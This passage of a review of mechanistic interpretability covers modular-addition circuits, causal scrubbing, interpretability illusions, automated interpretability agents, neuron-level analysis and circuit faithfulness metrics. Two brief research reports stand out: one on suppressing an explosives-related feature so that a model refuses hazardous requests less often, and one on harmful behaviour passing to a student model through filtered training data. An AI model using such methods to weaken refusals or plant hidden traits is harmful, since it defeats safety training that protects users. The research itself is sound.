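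On a single circle with 113 positions, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly by combining five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of the way round. An answer that is too high by 8 lands next to the right one on the frequency-14 circle, but almost opposite it on the frequency-35 circle. If all five circles count equally, this answer scores about 1.4 in total, against 5 for the right one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the process to a majority vote among neurons that are each biased in a different way.

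The explanation has consequences that Nanda and colleagues could check.

| If the explanation is right | Result |
|---|---|
| The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits contain only sines and cosines at the five frequencies | What these patterns leave out is less than 0.55% of the size of the weights |
| Reading the neurons' activity along those patterns gives the cosine and sine of the sum | A single term for the sum explains 93 to 98% of the variation in each reading |
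| The logits are a sum of five cosine waves | Five fitted numbers explain 95% of the variation in 1.4 million logits |
| The network needs these five frequencies and no others | Removing any one of them raised the error sharply; removing everything else cut it by 70% |

The researchers had seen the periodic patterns before they settled on the explanation, so the weight and activity results are partly the same evidence that suggested it. Removing frequencies is a harder test. The network improved when they deleted everything outside the explanation, which should have damaged it if the explanation had missed something important.

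The researchers also used the hypothesis to decide what to measure during training. The network first memorised its training examples and began to get other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through them. This delayed, seemingly sudden improvement is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues kept or removed the five frequencies at each stage and found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the scores on new sums improved. A list of components could not have shown this, because the same four heads and MLP layer are present throughout training.

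Multiplication shows even more clearly how a hypothesis can guide measurement. Earlier researchers had looked for the same waves in networks trained on modular multiplication and found every frequency in use, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) starts from the fact that multiplication turns into addition if each number is written as a power of some base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers reordered the numbers by their exponents, only a few clean frequencies remained. A search that ranked the ordinary frequencies would have missed this pattern and listed all of them as important.

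### Two explanations for the same circle

A circle in the network's activity does not prove that the network adds angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59, including one whose attention weights they held constant. That network also placed its numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is a point inside the circle, and the network worked out the answer from the line on which that point lies. The paper calls this algorithm the Pizza and the angle-adding one the Clock.

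The two algorithms make different predictions about how strongly a network should favour the right answer. With a single circle, the Clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. The Pizza gives it

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On a clock face, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The Pizza scores the right answer 0.97 for the first sum and 0.26 for the second. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the average falls at the centre of the circle and the score is 0.

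Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to one circle at a time. In the network with constant attention, accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference, which is consistent with the Clock.

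If nobody had thought of the Pizza algorithm, a fit of 75% might have been taken as modest support for the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in artificial data made with the Pizza algorithm, and that the reverse comparison gives the same figure. A good fit is therefore weak evidence until someone finds a measurement for which the rival explanations predict different results.

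### Turning a hypothesis into a formal test

Nanda and colleagues designed their tests for one explanation. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced a procedure that derives the test from the hypothesis itself. The researcher states which part of the network carries out each step of a simple algorithm. The procedure then replaces activations with others that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains.

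Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C doesn't matter. If so, replacing A's activity on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activity on (8, 0, 4) shouldn't hurt performance, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. Replacing C's activity with its activity on any other input shouldn't hurt performance either. The procedure works back from the output, chooses replacements at random, and makes them all in the same run. If A responds to the exact size of the number, or C carries something useful, performance drops.

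Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. One hypothesis explained in detail how two of the three important attention heads get their information, and it preserved 88% of the network's performance. Adding a detailed account of the third head reduced this to 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more of the network's activations to be replaced, which gives it more chances to fail. A high score is therefore only weak evidence for a vague hypothesis.

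A well-known explanation of induction heads did worse on this test. These heads help a model continue repeated text, so after "A B … A" they predict B. In the usual account, an earlier head records which token came before B, and the induction head matches that record to the current token. This account preserved only 35% of performance in a two-layer model, though many people would have accepted it without the test. A revised version, in which the head could compare three consecutive tokens and use some additional information, preserved 86%.

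Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that such negative results led the group to abandon interpretability within months. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. In the same online discussion, another researcher reported that the modular-addition explanation held up quite well under causal scrubbing. Shlegeris's group also found the scores hard to interpret, because nobody had established whether an explanation that preserves half of a model's performance is mostly right or nearly useless.

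Causal abstraction is a more general theory of when an algorithm counts as a correct simplification of a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a task that involves two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers use interchange interventions. These are activation patches for which the algorithm predicts the outcome in advance:

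1. Run the network on a base input, such as square, square, triangle, pentagon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, such as triangle, square, pentagon, pentagon. Now only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false".
3. Take the activity that supposedly records whether the first pair matches, and copy it from the source run into the base run.
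4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Now neither pair matches, so the network should answer "true".

Neither input produces "true" by itself, so the network is unlikely to pass by accident. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

A trained network may spread the information about whether a pair matches across many neurons. Researchers therefore usually train a mathematical map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps, but this can make the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. They matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the IOI task with 100% accuracy, although these models cannot do the task. Most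 researchers allow only linear maps, which avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. A test can therefore refute only the combination of an algorithm and some such assumption about how the network encodes its steps.

Both kinds of test also depend on the data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a dataset in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. No swap within that dataset can tell a neuron for "doctor" from a neuron for "male", although only one would suggest that the model is biased. Lee and colleagues support causal methods but argue that many current findings are still not refutable. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on one input and fails on a similar one, and researchers rarely say beforehand which results would count against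 their interpretation.

### Slow work on convenient problems

The most obvious objection to manual analysis is that there are not enough people to do it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their study took a lot of manual work for one task in a very small network, and that larger models will probably require automation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Formal tests don't help much with the shortage of people, because they check an explanation that someone has already worked out.

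Researchers also choose tasks they expect to understand. Geiger and colleagues say they picked the matching task partly because an obvious algorithm solves it. The IOI task also has an obvious solution, and mathematicians knew how to add on a circle long before networks were trained to do it. Successes on such tasks are a poor guide to how often the approach would work on a behaviour picked at random. Even within modular addition, Zhong and colleagues found that changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use circles at all.

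### The neuron that seemed to mean three things

People are also good at finding patterns, including ones that mean very little. Leavitt and Morcos compare looking through visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own expectations in an inkblot. The best-known demonstration in a language model is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The researchers studied BERT, which Google released in 2018, by reading the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its final layer.

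The top sentences for neuron 221 in a collection of Quora questions were all questions about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have a clear and convincing idea of what the neuron does.

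Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the random sets, so they were not imagining patterns everywhere. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Across the four collections in the study, neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

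This probably happened because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with a topic in common. The annotators also contributed some error. One found a pattern for just over half of the directions, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per direction. The study did find some more general structure, including neurons for which certain words became steadily more or less frequent as activation increased, in all four collections.

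This illusion is a serious problem for manual work, but it also supports the argument from refutability. The claim that neuron 221 detects questions about songs implies that it should not respond strongly to a sentence about a stadium. That claim failed once the researchers looked at sentences from Wikipedia. The illusion is a reason not to stop at a convincing list of examples.

### Committing to a prediction

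Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this by checking that the examples for each neuron come from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active only in one broad kind of text. New data is most useful when researchers choose it because their explanation might fail on it.

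Researchers can also preregister a study, which means writing down the prediction, the measure and what would count as failure before they see the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings turned out to be false positives. AI conferences and journals do not require it, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), but some interpretability researchers have begun doing it anyway. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, lists every registered prediction and whether it passed, failed or could not be scored. The researchers also trained extra models for a later replication and have not looked at them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports some of its preregistered results as "not shown" or "not resolved".

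Fixed thresholds make it harder to rescue a failed claim by weakening it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits its numerical thresholds with exposing a problem in attribution patching. Near the end of training, the method's estimates in a small transformer were negatively correlated with the measured effects of patching. Researchers without a fixed standard might have dismissed this as noise.

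When an experiment can be run for a dollar in 30 seconds, researchers can quietly try many versions and report the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that this makes preregistration more necessary, although some people consider it pointless for such experiments. The paper is about experiments on how AI agents behave, but the same reasoning applies to patching, where a researcher could try several metrics and sets of counterfactual prompts in an afternoon.

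Other researchers can also try to break a published explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) re-examined networks that two other teams had said they understood, trained on a more general version of modular addition. Both accounts had missed much of the structure. The study tested its own account with compact proofs, a method that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes as turning an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance. A better explanation allows a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. The new account produced guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the others worked differently, so their failed proofs had correctly shown that the explanation did not apply to them.

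These safeguards can expose a wrong hypothesis, but researchers still have to think of the right one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the need to work out which hypotheses to test as a clear limitation of causal abstraction, because researchers who choose badly may miss structure that is really there. For example, when the Clock failed on one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, someone had to come up with the Pizza as an alternative.

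## The case for letting AI agents propose the hypotheses

People who build interpretability agents agree that explanations have to be proposed and then challenged, but they think a language model can do both. The agent still guesses, experiments and revises, but it repeats the cycle far more often than researchers could.

Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. A biologist may have to grow new cells to repeat an experiment, but an interpretability researcher can run a network on the same prompt a thousand times, changing a different neuron each time, for very little money. The main expense is the time researchers spend deciding what to try next. Wang and colleagues looked closely at 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small and still skipped some checks for lack of time. If agents make these decisions, they could study thousands of components as closely as people used to study one, and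 run the tedious checks too.

Unlike one-pass labelling methods, agents can test a label before settling on it. For the BERT neuron that seemed to detect questions about songs, an agent could have written sentences on other subjects and measured the neuron's response. Agents can also log every hypothesis they reject.

Coming up with the right explanation is harder to automate. Agents can quickly propose many explanations, and some can search more papers than a person could read in a lifetime, but the right one may not be among those they propose.

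### From known functions to real neurons

In 2023, MIT researchers built one of the first such systems, which they called an automated interpretability agent. They gave a language model a function that it could run but not read, and asked it to work out what the function did. The agent chose inputs, looked at the outputs, formed a hypothesis and chose more inputs to test it. If the function imitated a neuron that responds to road vehicles, for example, the agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", notice the strong response to "car", and then try "plane" and "boat" to check whether the neuron responds to transport in general.

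The functions came from FIND, a benchmark the same team built. It includes numerical functions, operations on text and imitation neurons. The team knew how each function worked, so it could check the agent's descriptions, which is rarely possible with a real network. Even the best agent failed on almost half of the functions. It often described the overall behaviour correctly but missed details that applied to only some inputs.

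The group's next system, MAIA (2024), studied neurons in real vision models. It could search for images that activate a neuron, generate new ones and edit them to see which part of the picture mattered. Its descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour about as well as those written by human experts. But someone still had to tell MAIA which neuron to study, and a large language model has too many neurons and features for anyone to know which to study first.

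### Testing rival labels for one feature

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied this approach to language models and added a search for the features. In their system, InterpAgent, one agent finds features and another explains them. They tested it mainly on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The explaining agent works as follows:

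1. Start with one or more hypotheses about what activates the feature, such as a one-pass label.
2. For each hypothesis, write 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar control prompts that should not.
3. Run all the prompts through the model and record the feature's activity.
4. Score each hypothesis on seven measures. These include versions of the detection and fuzzing tests, a language model's opinion of the label, and the gap in activity between the two sets of prompts.
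5. Rank the hypotheses on each measure and average the ranks. Look at where they did badly and write new hypotheses that differ from the earlier ones.
6. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same hypothesis stays on top and new control prompts reveal no more counterexamples.

If two hypotheses with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as having more than one meaning. It did this for a feature that could be described as responding either to code and equations or to medical research terms.

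The loop also corrected the label of another feature. Its one-pass label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology. When the agent tested this label, matching prompts activated the feature no more than the controls did. The label had missed that the text was in French. The agent's best replacement, which described informal French in discussions of technology, passed the same test, with an activation gap between matching prompts and controls that was 2.5 times the typical spread within each set.

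It is less clear how often the loop improves a label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each one-pass label with the labels from up to four rounds of refinement and counted how often a refined label ranked first.

| Model running the loop | Features | One-pass label ranked first | A refined label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
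| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They interpret this as a consistent improvement. But each original label is compared with up to four refined ones, so if all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. Refined labels from Gemini and Claude came first at about that rate, and those from GPT-4o mini did so less often. The figures therefore don't show that a typical refined label is better than the original. A fairer test would compare only the agent's final choice with the original, on prompts that weren't used to make the choice. All three models are also well behind the best ones now available, which may write better hypotheses and control prompts.

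The economic argument is stronger. With GPT-4o mini, the loop takes 13 calls to the language model and about three minutes per feature. It costs 0.6 cents, 34 times as much as a one-pass label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, would cost just over 12 cents per feature. Running the loop on a million features would cost about $6,000 with GPT-4o mini and $124,000 with GPT-5.4. A large AI company could easily afford either, though one-pass labels from GPT-4o mini would cost only about $200.

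### Finding features worth explaining

InterpAgent's other loop starts from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". It looks for features that distinguish one group of prompts from the rest:

1. Run a varied set of prompts through the model and record the activity of every feature on each prompt.
2. Compress each prompt's long list of activities into at most 200 numbers that keep most of the variation.
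3. Connect each prompt to the 15 prompts whose numbers are closest to its own. This produces a nearest-neighbour graph, in which prompts that the model represents similarly form clusters.
4. For each cluster, test whether each feature is more active inside it than outside. Keep the features with large differences that are unlikely to be due to chance, after allowing for the number of tests.
5. Have a language model screen the remaining candidates for relevance, and pass the best ones to the explaining agent.

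Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked the clusters on 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, using a score that is 0 for random groups and 1 for groups that match the languages perfectly. The graph's clusters scored 0.32, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 for two standard clustering methods. With 17 languages and 200 prompts in each, the graph method scored only about 0.02 and split the prompts into 271 groups. They attribute the drop in score to the smaller amount of data.

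The statistical tests also let many features through. In the search for features specific to five language families, they returned 8,353 candidates, and the language model that screened them kept only 69. Those 69 were more active on text from the right family than on random text, but the search had selected them for nearly the same property.

Interventions provide better evidence. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a feature that the agent had linked to Spanish, the model completed "Hello, my name is" with "Carlos" and a Costa Rican university instead of "Michael" and the University of Iowa. In another test, the agent looked for features related to explosives. Suppressing the top one made the model less likely to refuse a hazardous request, but it still answered harmless questions and refused an unrelated illicit request. The demonstration used only a handful of prompts, so it doesn't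 show how reliable the method would be in a safety audit.

InterpAgent's search was also compared with manual work. Other researchers had spent about a day finding four neurons that help a small transformer trained on Python code close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so a search for differences between the two could not have found it. As with the circuit searches, the choice of comparison limited what the search could find, and a person still makes that choice because the finder needs prompts sorted into labelled groups.

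### Drawing hypotheses from earlier research

InterpAgent's hypotheses are short descriptions of what activates a feature. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a more ambitious system that also proposes new behaviours to look for, mechanisms that might explain them and ways to use those mechanisms. One agent writes the hypotheses, a second runs the experiments, a third checks the results and a fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment.

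The hypothesis agent relies on a graph of about 13,000 papers and blog posts about how AI models work. A language model read each document and recorded its findings, its limitations, and the model parts, behaviours and methods it covered. Given a research topic, the agent retrieves relevant studies, follows citations and other links between them, and looks for combinations that few people have tried. A second graph covers 43 million papers from 26 fields, so the agent can also borrow ideas from other fields. When Wang, Fang and colleagues removed the first graph, the hypotheses became less varied.

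One of Mechanist's studies began with psychological research on how people reason about each other's beliefs. Suppose a model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. The model may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Mechanist hypothesized that different components handle the two questions. It ranked the attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, by their importance to each question, then switched off the highest-ranked ones.

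| Heads switched off | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| Top head for James's belief | 34% | 71% |
| Top heads for the fact | 100% | 21% |

Switching off random heads had little effect. Without the fact heads, the model nearly always gives James's answer (last row), which suggests that these heads work by overriding the belief stated in the prompt. Mechanist then amplified whichever heads suited the question. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in a 410-million-parameter model, 8.8 points in Pythia-1B and 3.5 points in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Because the gain shrank as the models grew, the method may not help much larger ones.

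Another study extended research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it. Mechanist trained a teacher model to give unsafe advice about laboratory work, collected its answers to other laboratory questions and kept only those that GPT-4o judged safe. It then trained a student model on these answers. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3% for a student whose teacher had not been trained to give unsafe advice.

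If this result holds up, screening training data for harmful content is not enough to keep it safe. But the same result could appear if GPT-4o had missed some subtly bad advice. The paper also identifies the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. This matters because the teacher and student in such experiments normally start from the same model.

Wang, Fang and colleagues tested how well Mechanist runs experiments by giving it the main claims of 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and asking it to check them. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Mechanist was weakest on safety papers, at 67%. There is less evidence that its hypotheses are good. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated them as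 more novel, important and testable than those of two other systems, but such ratings don't measure how many of the hypotheses are true. The researchers recommend that people set the goals and decide what counts as success.

### Going back to neurons

An agent that studies sparse autoencoder features depends on how well the autoencoder represents the original model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argues that researchers can skip the autoencoder. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled every neuron in GPT-2. By that project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The essay proposes that researchers study a model's neurons and circuits directly and "run experiments at agentic scale to test explanations".

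Researchers stopped treating neurons as the basic unit of analysis largely because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that the network had too few neurons for each concept to have its own.

Cammarata now believes the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. If Cammarata is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes in pictures without cats or cars, and respond less strongly to cats and cars whose V shape is hidden.

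The essay calls the general pattern "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and later detects related things. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Following the neuron through training reveals the connection between these, which someone who looked only at the trained model might miss.

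Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit from InceptionV1 that helped introduce the idea of superposition. The network appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

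The last layer of InceptionV1 had been even more discouraging, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and then found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions were broader, such as one for many kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

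Architecture alone may not explain the jump from almost none to nearly all, because weak tools had made the old layer look worse than it was, according to the essay. Finding a pattern is also limited evidence, since annotators in the BERT study found patterns even for random directions. Stronger evidence would be a neuron's description surviving attempts to disprove it, and agents could run such tests on every neuron in the layer.

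A neuron's positive and negative activity can mean different things, so each sign counts as a separate "neuron pole". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weight researchers give to weak activity and on what they count as one job. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which could be one job or several.

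### The evidence from language models

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than any other.

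Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. A harder test would compare the activating passages with others on the same subject that leave the neuron inactive.

In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the method could undo. They could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Descriptions were most accurate when a neuron was highly active, which is also when the model depended on it most.

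A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports the return to neurons for a different reason. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for prompts about two otherwise unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a clear account of one neuron is still only a small part of an explanation.

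*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful in practice by using them to detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons. The chosen neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew excitement and criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but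 did not think it changed the outlook much.

Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far. It remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This reply considerably narrows the disagreement with Hilton. Researchers could accurately describe nearly every neuron and still understand very little about how millions of them work together to produce an answer. Potts's objection is somewhat weaker since Goodfire published its measurements in November, though these cover only one model in detail.

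inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement of active neurons on 23 open models. For each one, inneratom-ai calculated how many neurons it needs per token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. It also rises with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

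Explaining everything a large model does on one token could therefore mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear description. No team of people could do this, which is partly an argument for agents. But a single behaviour may involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be small and faithful.

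According to the same study, an expert's neurons may look selective because the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so its neurons see only a narrow range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the router depends less on the token itself. The claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job also remains untested on that model, although inneratom-ai plans to test it.

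Another critic, writing as testingthewaters, asks what text the results are based on. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) argues that explanations are most valuable when they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing them on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The BERT neuron is a simple example of the same problem. An agent can write unusual prompts like these in seconds, but only if it or the person directing it thinks to look beyond ordinary text. Goodfire has not replied beneath this post or inneratom-ai's.

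## Whether circuits found by search hold up better than circuits found by hand

Researchers first judged circuit searches by overlap, the share of a hand-made circuit's parts that the algorithm also found. Conmy and colleagues used this measure for ACDC, and Syed and colleagues used it for edge attribution patching. Both treated the hand-made circuits as correct, even though the best known of them, for indirect object identification (IOI), had failed one of the tests its discoverers ran on it.

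Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit works. If a signal has to pass through ten components in a row, a search that finds nine of them scores 90%, but the signal never reaches the output. Hanna and colleagues saw a similar failure in GPT-2 small, where one circuit from the single-gradient method contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit but reproduced none of the model's performance. On the Greater-Than task, a circuit with similar overlap reproduced 51%. Overlap can underrate a circuit too. If two heads are interchangeable, a search scores lower for picking the one that the researchers left out.

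Hanna and colleagues therefore compared methods by faithfulness, which needs no answer key:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − model's score on the counterfactual) / (model's score on the clean prompt − model's score on the counterfactual)

If the model scores 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, a circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of 0.8. The goal was to find circuits that reached at least 0.85 with only 1 or 2% of the model's connections. In principle, anyone can use this test to compare a circuit found by hand with one found by search.

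### What a faithfulness score depends on

Circuits' faithfulness scores are comparable only if researchers measure them in the same way, and they rarely do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven well-known studies and found that no two used exactly the same patching method. Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit, which was found by hand, recovered 87% of the model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders rescored it, changing one choice in the method at a time.

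| Change to the original test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace the activity on single connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use activity from one other prompt instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit says each head matters | Lower |
| Average the replacement activity over more prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

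The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis replaced single connections and distinguished between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues think this result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident, and might have led them to a different circuit.

The choice in the last row of the table can change a score enormously. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and by 1. The averages are 2.05 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 98%. Scored separately, the prompts give 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Some individual IOI prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

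Miller and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but fails on many prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) offer a milder explanation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. In the circuits they studied, which were found by search, the worst scores came on prompts where the full model barely preferred either answer, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Before that division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The pattern remained even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. The extreme scores therefore come mostly from the measure, but this doesn't explain why the average score depends so much on the type of replacement.

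Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from programs, whose correct circuits are known. One of these models computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. An attention head in it needs each token's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. Token positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing that connection's activity with activity from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. But replacing the activity with zeros removes the position information and breaks the model.

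Both results are valid, but they answer different questions, depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. A similar mismatch largely explains why ACDC had done worse than chance on a compiled list-reversing model. The answer key listed the connections that matter when activity is replaced with zeros, but the search had replaced it with activity from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues matched the key to the replacement used in the search, ACDC and two rival methods recovered both compiled circuits perfectly.

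### Six circuits under the same tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict statistical tests:

- **Preservation.** On random examples of the task, the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The test allows anything from 40 to 60%.
- **Localisation.** Knock out the circuit. How well the rest of the model does on an example should then have no statistical relationship to how well the full model does.
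- **Minimality.** Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its connections, and record how little changes. Repeat this many times. Every real connection should matter more than at least 90% of these presumably idle ones.

| Circuit | Who or what found it | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Known by construction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
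| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Apparently ACDC | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | People | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | People | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | People, later simplified | Fail | Fail | Fail |

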